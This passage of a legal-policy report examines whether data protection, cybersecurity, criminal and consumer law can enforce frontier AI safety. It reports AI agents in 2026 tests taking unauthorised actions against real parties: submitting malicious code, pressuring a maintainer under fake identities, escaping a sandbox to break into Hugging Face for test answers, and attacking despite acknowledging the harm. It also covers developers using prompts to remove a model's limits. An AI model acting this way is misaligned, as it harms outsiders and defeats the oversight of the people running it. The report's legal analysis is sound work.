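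Regulators seem to read the law the same way. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which reviews five years of supervising AI in Ireland, has chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. All of these concern how companies use people's data. An Irish official who asked a developer for its pathogen tests would have to explain how the tests relate to one of these subjects.

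### Can a regulator halt a model?

Orders to stop processing personal data have more force than impact assessments. The GDPR lets a regulator ban processing temporarily or permanently, and a chatbot can't operate without processing its users' messages. In 2023, an Italian order took a leading model off the national market within days. X's promise over Grok shows that a regulator can also interfere with training, which most rules on services offered to the public don't cover. A ban could even cover a model used only internally, if the developer was feeding it personal data.

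But the developer can get such an order lifted by fixing the privacy problem. ChatGPT returned to Italy with a new privacy notice and an age check, and the model's capabilities had not changed. An Italian order also protects only people in Italy, so the developer can keep running the model everywhere else.

A regulator worried about a dangerous model could perhaps use a breach of data protection law as a pretext for banning it, and would probably find such a breach in the training data of most large models. But the GDPR requires a regulator's measures to be proportionate, so a court would ask whether the breach justified the ban. The tactic would also work best against developers that were careless with personal data, who don't necessarily have the most dangerous models.

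Orders to delete a model would be more drastic, and American consumer regulators have experience with them. Under data protection law, deletion would still have to be justified by how the developer obtained or used personal data.

### Dangers that involve nobody's data

Hacking is the dangerous capability closest to data protection law, because hackers often steal personal records. If a criminal uses a frontier model to break into a hospital, the regulator can fine the hospital for weak security, as Singapore's did with SingHealth, but the model's developer never held the patients' records. The developer would be more exposed if its own agent broke into the hospital during a test and copied the records. Even then, the regulator would be punishing the developer for taking the records rather than for losing control of the agent. The regulator would have no case if the agent had instead shut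 down a power station without touching any personal data, even though this would have done more damage.

Data protection law has even less to do with the duty to keep a model stoppable. The GDPR gives people some right to have a human review important automated decisions about them, such as a refused loan. That lets an applicant challenge the decision, but it doesn't require engineers to be able to turn off the system that made it. An agent that disabled its own off switch while designing computer chips might never have handled anyone's personal information, in which case the GDPR wouldn't apply. The GDPR's security rules require companies to keep their systems available and resilient, but not to be able to shut them down.

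## What can cybersecurity and criminal law punish?

In Singapore, Australia and Japan, the main duties in cybersecurity law apply to operators of critical infrastructure. Frontier developers are usually not among them, so these duties usually cannot be used to make a developer secure its model weights, even though cybersecurity law protects computer systems regardless of what they hold.

Criminal law applies to everyone, but it mostly punishes people who meant to do harm or knew what they were doing. Chinese courts have jailed developers who deliberately disabled a model's safeguards to sell sexual content. It is much harder to say who commits a crime, if anyone does, when an AI agent targets strangers and no person told it to. This happened during a British government test in July 2026.

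### Laws for power grids and hospitals

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 applies mainly to owners of computer systems that the government has designated as essential to services such as energy, banking and health care. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 is similar, but many of the critical assets are defined in the Act itself. Japan's law on "active cyber defence", passed in May 2025, imposes reporting duties, which were due to start by November 2026, on infrastructure companies that the government designates under an economic security law.

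| Country | Who must report | What they must report | Maximum penalty for a company that doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Owners of designated critical systems | Listed incidents affecting those systems, within two hours | S$100,000 (a little under US$80,000) |
| Australia | Operators of critical assets | Incidents that seriously disrupt essential services, within 12 hours; lesser ones, including loss of confidential data, within 72 hours | Roughly A$85,000 (about US$56,000) |
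| Japan | Designated infrastructure companies | Intrusions affecting their most important computers | ¥2 million (about US$13,000), and only for disobeying an order to comply |

These are small sums for a frontier developer. They matter more to a power company, which depends on the same government for its licence.

Other countries have the same pattern. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties in the twenty jurisdictions they studied use channels set up under other areas of law. The duties therefore apply to those the older law already covered, mostly organisations that use AI rather than those that build the models.

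### Who has to report stolen model weights?

Suppose a thief copies the weights of an unreleased model from a frontier developer's servers in California. The theft exposes no personal data, and the company's chatbot keeps working.

In Singapore, the developer would have no duty to report the theft unless the government had designated its servers as critical. Under a 2024 amendment, owners of critical systems must also report some incidents at suppliers whose computers connect to those systems. But even if a Singapore bank with such a system used one of the developer's other models, the server storing the unreleased model would rarely connect to the bank's computers.

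Australia's law comes closer because it covers loss of confidentiality as well as loss of service, so the theft would be serious enough to report. It also applies to some companies that store or process data for government agencies or infrastructure operators, and a developer with such customers might qualify. But the law doesn't treat assets outside Australia as critical infrastructure.

Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 requires businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report ransom payments within 72 hours. A developer with an Australian business over that threshold would have to tell the government if it paid the thief to keep quiet, but not if it refused to pay.

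Japan's law wouldn't apply either, since training AI models is not one of the designated infrastructure sectors. So in all three countries the developer could probably say nothing without being penalised. The government wouldn't learn that a criminal group or a foreign state now had the model, and infrastructure operators wouldn't be warned to prepare for attacks.

Some other laws, like China's Cybersecurity Law, cover far more companies. The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law for important sectors, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that these deadlines apply whether or not the incident involves personal data. The directive would apply to a developer only if it belonged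 to a covered sector, perhaps as a cloud computing provider. In the United States, a 2023 rule from the securities regulator requires listed companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors. That rule could cover Alphabet or Meta, but not a privately held developer.

Stealing a model's weights is a crime almost everywhere. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres, and a jury later convicted him. But in cases like this the developer is the victim, and prosecuting the thief does not oblige it to guard its weights better. Police may also never learn of a theft that the developer does not report.

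Governments could close much of this gap without an AI act. Singapore's 2024 amendment provides for "entities of special cybersecurity interest", which hold sensitive information or perform functions that matter to the country. These entities would have to report breaches of data confidentiality, so a developer in this category would have to report stolen weights even if its services kept running. Australia's home affairs minister can already declare additional assets critical. These powers are a good argument that existing law is enough, at least for weight security and incident reporting. They would do little about servers in California but would matter more if frontier developers kept copies of their models in Singaporean or Australian data centres.

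### What a prosecutor has to prove

Criminal law doesn't depend on anyone designating a company as important. To convict a developer, though, a prosecutor generally has to establish four things:

- An act: someone did what the law forbids. Failing to do something counts only if the law already required it, so skipping a safety test is not normally a crime.
- A mental state: the person intended the result, knew the relevant facts or was reckless, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. Gross negligence is enough for only a few crimes, such as manslaughter.
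- Causation: the act led to the harm, for crimes that require harm. Another person's free choice can break the link. In 2007, Britain's highest court quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had supplied heroin to someone who injected it and died, because the victim had chosen to inject it.
- A link to the company: the prosecutor has to connect the crime to the company as well as to whoever committed it.

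If a user followed a chatbot's instructions and killed someone, the developer could use the reasoning of the heroin case in its defence. Prosecutors can sometimes avoid this defence by charging the developer with helping the user, but then they generally have to prove that someone at the company meant to help or knew what the user was planning.

Countries differ most on when a company can be held responsible for a crime. In the United States, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work if the employee acted at least partly for the company's benefit. English law has traditionally required that someone at the very top had a guilty mind, though Parliament has relaxed this for economic crimes. Australia's federal criminal code lets prosecutors rely on a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. Japan's Penal Code doesn't apply to companies, so prosecutors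 can charge a company only under other statutes that expressly allow it.

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 is the closest English law comes to punishing a company for skipping its tests. The prosecutor must prove a gross breach of a duty of care in which senior management played a substantial part, but doesn't have to prove that any individual is guilty. The act covers duties owed when supplying goods or services, and the fine has no upper limit. But it applies only if someone has died, and the developer could still argue that the user's own choice caused the death.

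### The makers of Alien Chat

On December 3, 2026, a Shanghai appeal court upheld prison sentences of four years and 18 months for two people behind Alien Chat, an AI companion app. Beijing News' *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (2026) calls the case China's first in which an AI service provider received a prison sentence over pornography. Police had arrested the pair in April 2024 after a user complained.

The defendants connected their app to a foreign model rather than training their own, and wrote system prompts, which are standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. By the time police shut it down, the app had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had taken more than 3.63 million yuan (about $540,000) in membership fees, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). Examiners sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and judged 3,618 of them obscene.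 Those chats involved 141 of the 150 users, so they were hard to attribute to a few unusual customers.

In September 2025, the trial court found that the defendants had used their prompts to break through the model's ethical limits. South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the defendants told the model in one prompt to expect "graphic violence, dark topics and explicit sexual content". The prompt was important evidence of intent. The main defendant's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, said it was only meant to make the model more intelligent and emotionally responsive, and that the foreign models tended to give sexual replies anyway.

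Officials had trouble deciding what the crime was. Police first investigated the app for illegal use of an information network and detained the main defendant on suspicion of producing obscene material. Prosecutors charged the defendants with disseminating it. The first court convicted them of producing it, and the appeal court changed this to producing and disseminating.

The labels matter because they imply different views of who made the content. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that the developers had supplied a tool and at most helped users, so it was odd to punish them when nobody had charged the users. Zhou added that the chats were private and that officials could have started with a warning or an order to fix the app. The CAC took that approach in September 2026 with the Jiangsu company that had skipped its security assessment.

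A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, dealt with the question of authorship more fully. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利* (2026) describes a group of six led by a former AI programmer at a large games company. They disabled a model's protections against sexual content and sold a service that generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. They earned only about $24,000. The court sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

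The defendants in Yuyao argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built. Because the defendants had substantial control over the output, the court found a direct causal link between their conduct and the obscene images.

This reasoning could also count against frontier developers, who have far more control over a model than any app maker. But the court stressed that generative models usually come with safety filters and are not criminal tools in themselves. The defendants were guilty because they had deliberately adapted a general-purpose model to produce obscene content. A developer whose users defeated its safeguards would have a good defence.

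Obscenity is also an unusually easy crime to apply to AI, because producing the material for profit is itself the offence. Giving dangerous scientific advice is rarely a crime in itself. For example, US law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction only if the teacher intends the teaching to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the student intends to use it that way. A developer that sells the same chatbot to millions of people would seldom know that a particular user had this intent.

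### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

American prosecutors have tested how far criminal law extends to a frontier developer. On April 21, 2026, after prosecutors had read the accused gunman's chat logs with ChatGPT, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports the allegation that the chatbot gave tactical advice on weapons, timing and location.

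Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). The legal theory is that OpenAI aided the crime, and Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally guilty. Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors need evidence about people at OpenAI or about the company itself. A murder case on this theory would be very hard to win if OpenAI staff learned of the conversations only after the shooting.

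The investigation's main value may be the evidence it uncovers. Prosecutors subpoenaed more than two years of OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on when the company reports crimes to the police. They also asked for organisation charts and a list of everyone who works on ChatGPT. A safety researcher could not demand any of this. The documents might show that managers knew of a danger and ignored it, which would make a charge of recklessness more plausible.

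Florida later sued OpenAI in a separate civil case. The Florida Attorney General said at the time that the criminal investigation was ongoing.

### Why users are easier to prosecute

The same office had much less difficulty with people who misused AI. One man in Florida received a 135-year sentence for possessing child abuse images, some of them AI-generated. A user who asks for illegal material knows what they are asking for, and the prompts may survive as evidence.

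In the best-known Japanese case, the Tokyo District Court convicted a man in October 2024 of creating malware with generative AI and gave him a suspended three-year prison sentence. He had no special computing background and had combined pieces of code from several chatbots. Japan's Penal Code punishes people who create malware for use on other people's machines, so prosecutors didn't need to find an infected computer. A criminal law can therefore apply before any damage is done, as long as the prosecutor can prove the purpose.

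The companies whose chatbots he used faced no charges. Japan's Supreme Court had made such cases difficult in 2011, when it upheld the acquittal of the programmer behind Winny, a file-sharing program that many people used to copy films and music. The court held that someone who supplies a general-purpose program is an accomplice only if they know of a specific, imminent offence or accept that a substantial share of users will probably use the program illegally. Most large AI models have so many lawful uses that their developers would easily avoid liability under this test.

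British law is somewhat stricter about hacking tools. Under section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, supplying a program is a crime if the supplier believes that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with strong hacking skills might seem to fit this description, especially if its own tests had revealed those skills. Prosecutors would have to deal with the model's many legitimate uses, including defending computers. The offence also creates an awkward incentive not to test models, because a developer that had never tested its model would be less likely to hold the belief required for the offence.

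Singapore's 2025 changes to its Penal Code took the easier approach of targeting people who use AI to make illegal images. To be liable, a developer would still have to abet the offence, for example by intentionally helping a user commit it. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, went further by including an offence of making or supplying AI models optimised to create child abuse images. Legislatures can evidently criminalise making or supplying a model when it has an obvious illegal purpose, but a general-purpose model with a dangerous capability is harder to define as contraband.

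### The July 2026 test

In all these cases, a person wanted something illegal or at least knew about it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a case in which nobody did.

In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The target was a simulated network, but the agents had access to the real internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

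In the worst episode, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge, who refused, to accept it. AISI stopped the test within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no resulting harm, but said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases. It also accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access as models improved.

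A related incident earlier that month did more damage. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, also with some safeguards off, when the agents escaped a closed test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, apparently because they had inferred that it held the test answers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own agents five days later.

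### Who could be guilty?

An AI model is not a legal person, so it can't commit an offence. The possible defendants in the British case are the AISI staff who ran the test, AISI itself and Anthropic.

Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it a crime to cause a computer to do something intending to gain unauthorised access to a program or data, if the person knows at the time that the access is unauthorised. AISI's staff started the agents, but intended them to attack a simulated network that AISI had set up. It is also doubtful that the physical act of the offence took place, because anyone may propose a change to a public software project.

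Section 3 looks more promising for a prosecutor because it covers reckless as well as deliberate damage to computers, and under it doing an act includes causing one to be done. But HSF Kramer points out that the recklessness concerns the harm that an unauthorised act might do. The person must still know about the act, and an operator who has no idea that an agent is attacking an outside computer doesn't meet that requirement.

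Prosecuting AISI itself would raise a further problem because it is part of a government department, and British statutes generally don't bind the Crown unless they say so or clearly imply it. Its individual officials don't have this general protection. Anthropic is an even less likely defendant, since it supplied a model to a government tester and had no part in running the exercise.

The law gives courts no way to attribute an agent's reasoning to the person who started it, so that reasoning can't supply the missing knowledge. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with bad justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would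 harm real people. Courts might consider this behaviour reckless in a human being.

American law has a similar gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, punishes people who intentionally access computers without authorisation. Alston & Bird (2026), a US law firm, has no doubt that a person who knowingly did what OpenAI's agents did would be committing a crime, but considers the legal question more complex when the agent acted on its own.

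A court could try to treat an AI agent like an employee, whose employer must sometimes pay for wrongs the employer knew nothing about. HSF Kramer calls this idea untested for AI. In England, it would mainly help victims claim compensation. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) suggests another route to compensation, based on the old rule that people who keep something dangerous on their land are liable if it escapes. It notes that no English court has yet decided a case about accidental access to another party's database.

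### Did any authority act?

AISI notified GitHub, the platform that hosted the software project, and contacted others the agents had affected. It also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AISI's report describes no police inquiry or regulatory action. The clearest breach was contractual, because GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. Lowenstein Sandler, another US law firm, thinks contract may be the most immediate legal basis for action in such cases.

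More officials took an interest in OpenAI, whose agents had completed a real break-in. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation concerning consumer protection law, not hacking (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

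A civil lawsuit the same month asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If the suit succeeded, it could produce a binding order to contain the agents, which criminal law had not done.

The usual reporting duties were little help because they mostly fall on the organisation that is attacked. Hugging Face might have had to notify regulators if the intruder had taken personal data, but data protection and cybersecurity laws did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had escaped. OpenAI didn't know about the escape until Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so a duty to report would have achieved little without a duty to monitor the agents.

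The next organisation to lose control of an agent will have a weaker defence that nobody could have foreseen such behaviour, as Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out. AISI's agents began their unauthorised actions on July 25, four days after OpenAI's announcement.

But carelessness isn't a hacking offence just because the harm was foreseeable. Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm to computers. Such an offence would let prosecutors examine how the operator had contained and monitored its agents, even if nobody had intended an attack. It would also expose people who test dangerous models to prosecution, so lawmakers would need to protect careful testing to avoid discouraging it.

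## When can consumer law punish a broken safety promise?

Consumer law can punish a developer for telling customers that it ran a safety test when it didn't. It works less well on promises about the future, and hardly at all on vague statements that a company takes safety seriously. Some consumer laws also ban unfair practices regardless of what the company said about them, so they might apply to a developer that quietly skipped its tests. American officials and nonprofits tried both approaches against frontier developers in 2026.

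### Misleading and unfair conduct

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if a company says or leaves out something likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning that it could affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material.

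A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act on frontier AI before anyone is hurt.

Congress wrote this test into the act in 1994, after a backlash against the FTC for using its powers too ambitiously. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the FTC proposed in 1978 to limit television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. The Washington Post ridiculed the idea, and Congress cut back the agency's powers. The FTC would risk the same reaction if it called frontier AI development itself unfair.

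The Australian Consumer Law bans misleading or deceptive conduct in business, again without any need to prove intent. Breaking that general ban carries no fine, so to get one the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) has to use narrower sections on false claims about goods or services, such as claims about their quality. The law treats a promise or other claim about the future as misleading unless the company had reasonable grounds for it, and the company has to produce evidence of those grounds. Australia has traditionally had no general ban on unfair practices, only a narrower one on "unconscionable" conduct.

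Under a formula Australia's parliament adopted in 2022, the maximum fine for each breach is the greater of A$50 million (about US$33 million) and three times the benefit the company gained. If a court can't work out the benefit, the second figure becomes 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach, or over 12 months if the breach was shorter. This could easily happen in a safety case, since the benefit of skipping a test is hard to value. Adjusted turnover covers only sales connected with Australia. A developer with A$1 billion in such sales over that period would face a maximum fine of A$300 million.

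The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can get an order against the company and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 order about users' privacy.

### When does a safety framework become a claim?

Suppose a developer says in its safety framework that it tests whether every new model can help people develop biological weapons, and then releases one without that test. The developer might argue that it wrote the framework for researchers and governments, and that almost nobody reads such a document before subscribing to a chatbot. A regulator would have a better case if the developer had repeated the claim on a product page or in a sales pitch to a bank.

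The wording matters even more:

| What the developer says | What the regulator has to show | Strength of the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We tested this model for biological risks before release." | The developer ran no such test, or a much weaker one | Strong |
| "We will pause if a model crosses our danger line." | The developer had no intention of pausing or no reasonable grounds for the promise, or kept repeating it after changing its mind | Uncertain |
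| "Safety is at the heart of what we do." | The statement has a definite meaning, and it is false | Weak |

Safety frameworks consist largely of promises. In the United States, breaking a promise isn't automatically deception, because the company may have meant it at the time. The FTC has often avoided this problem with privacy policies by treating a standing policy as a claim about what the company currently does. It could treat a safety framework the same way, at least until the developer changes the text.

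The proof would be in the company's own records, which both regulators can demand. The ACCC can also order a company to substantiate a claim it made in promoting a product, without first having evidence that the claim is false. Internal emails could also be evidence. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Emails like these don't prove deception on their own, but they could if OpenAI had told customers that it had tested its models with appropriate security checks.

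The developer could also argue that its customers got what they paid for. Skipping a pathogen test doesn't make a chatbot worse at writing emails, and most of the people endangered aren't customers. The presumption that safety claims are material would help the FTC, but a court might decide that the presumption covers only claims about users' own safety.

Penalties for false environmental claims are an encouraging precedent. In 2024 Australia's Federal Court fined the fund manager Vanguard A$12.9 million (about US$8.5 million) for falsely telling investors that it screened the bonds in a fund against ethical criteria, when the screening left out a large share of them. The court applied equivalent rules for financial products. A developer that claimed to test all its models but skipped some would be in much the same position.

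### Exaggerated AI claims

The FTC's completed cases about AI claims have mostly concerned products that didn't work as advertised. DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. The FTC said the company had never tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the agency ordered Workado to stop making unsupported claims about a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but in independent testing the tool was 53% accurate on general writing.

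The case against Evolv, which sold AI weapon scanners to schools, concerns physical safety more directly than the others. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated what its scanners could detect, and that the scanners had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Under a settlement in November 2024, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

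The FTC has also reversed itself. In 2024 it took action against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews, for giving users the means to deceive others. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that a company should not be punished for a tool with lawful uses because some customers might misuse it. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr. A frontier developer could use the same argument to defend a model that is useful to both honest biologists and terrorists.

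The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025 over its AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft had added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the annual price of the Personal plan by 45%, from A$109 to A$159. The ACCC alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers to accept the higher price or cancel, and hid a third option to keep the old plan without Copilot. Customers saw this option only if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds in November 2025, before the court ruled.

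None of these cases concerned a severe risk, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

### Orders to delete models

In several privacy cases, the FTC has made companies delete AI models as well as the data used to build them, so that the companies don't profit from data they had no right to use. Everalbum, a photo storage app, had to delete its facial recognition models in 2021 after misleading users about how it used their photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete any algorithms built from data it had collected from young children without their parents' permission.

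An order like this would hurt a frontier developer far more than most fines, because it could force the developer to destroy a model that was very expensive to train. But, as under data protection law, the order would have to be based on the use of wrongly obtained data, so it wouldn't cover a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained text. It also couldn't recall copies of a model that anyone can download.

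The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid is more useful for enforcing safety duties. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff followed, searched or publicly accused people the system had wrongly matched. The FTC called this unfair, partly because Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them.

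In the Rite Aid case, the FTC treated a missing test as part of an unfair practice, even though the case didn't depend on a promise to run one. A developer that skipped a pathogen test would still have a stronger defence than Rite Aid, whose system had already harmed people. The FTC would have to prove that the untested model was likely to cause substantial injury, which is difficult without the results of the missing test.

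### OpenAI's safety claims in court

In 2026, American states began using consumer law against a frontier developer's statements about safety. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents. The state says the company knew that ChatGPT was dangerous, and blames it for suicides, mass shootings and children's addiction. The state also wants the court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, an American privacy group.

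On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) describes a 73-page complaint that covers more than harm to users. It also cites the escapes of OpenAI's agents from their test environments, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Arkansas asks the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work, and to ban self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values. If Arkansas wins, the court could end up using a statute about deceptive sales to enforce the duties to admit outside evaluators and halt dangerous work.

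Arkansas is seeking fines of $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. If a court counted each of 100,000 users as one violation, the basic fines alone would total $1 billion. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that states have used a similar consumer protection strategy to win $942 million from Meta.

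OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Its reply about teenagers may be a good defence to much of the case, but it doesn't address the complaint about escaped agents. On that complaint, the states will have to explain how a hacking test inside OpenAI misled chatbot subscribers.

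The FTC began its own investigation in the summer. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. It wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, and marketing materials, which would let it compare what the companies did with what they told customers. It also plans to make executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirms the investigation. The FTC had not made any formal accusation by then.

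Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, expects such investigations to turn voluntary safety statements into evidence. The article's main example is less convincing. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Claude models then got into the systems of three real organisations. This was a serious failure but not consumer deception, because the false statement was made to a model rather than a customer. A public claim that Anthropic kept its tests isolated would be a better basis for a case.

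### Can anyone enforce the White House accord?

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They promised "robust internal controls" to monitor what their models can do and stop the models from hacking. They also promised independent audits and a board committee to review internal reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the one-page text states no consequences for ignoring it.

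The administration presents the lack of penalties as a deliberate choice. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as a positive step towards industry self-regulation that leaves questions open. Companies understand their models better than officials do, and can update a voluntary standard faster than Congress can amend a law.

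Lina Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies decide how much oversight they need. This also creates a legal problem, because it is hard to prove that a company has broken a standard it defines for itself.

A breach of contract claim looks weak, since the companies got nothing definite in return for their promises, which leaves consumer law. An authority could act against a company that falsely announced it had hired an outside auditor, if the claim mattered to customers. It would be harder to act against a company that called feeble controls "robust", because the word is vague. Enforcement would be easier if the promises were more precise.

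The FTC is the obvious federal enforcer, but it's hard to predict whether it would act. Duball points out that Trump didn't include the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The next day, the agency confirmed that it was investigating AI companies. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's AI task force, which announced in October that companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents. He might therefore be keen to punish a company that embarrassed the administration, or reluctant to admit that the accord had failed. State attorneys general don't depend on the White House and could bring the same kind of case under state law.

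### The suit to halt frontier development

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The ban on unlawful practices lets plaintiffs sue under the statute over a breach of almost any other law. On November 12, four nonprofits used the statute to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

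Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including building systems that improve themselves and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. No statute bans either of these two practices by name, so the plaintiffs will have to show that each one breaks some other law or persuade the judge that it is unfair.

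The plaintiffs' best evidence comes from the companies' own statements. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a filing in which Anthropic warned the securities regulator that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs argue that the companies know they can't reliably control their models but keep making them more powerful. They add that the harm has begun, and give examples of agents getting into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

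None of the companies had filed a defence by November 13, but they have several good arguments. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits can probably rely on a 2023 ruling by California's Supreme Court, which let an organisation sue after it had spent its own resources fighting a business practice. But they would have to show that they spent their resources responding to the companies' conduct, not preparing the lawsuit.

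The companies can also point out that California already regulates frontier AI development through SB 53, which sets rules for how developers manage catastrophic risks but doesn't forbid them to build the models. Courts generally won't use the Unfair Competition Law to ban what the legislature has chosen to allow, and they are reluctant to use it to decide complex questions of economic policy. The companies would presumably add that a warning about the future isn't an admission of present wrongdoing, that AI has large benefits, and that a halt would leave Chinese developers free to continue.

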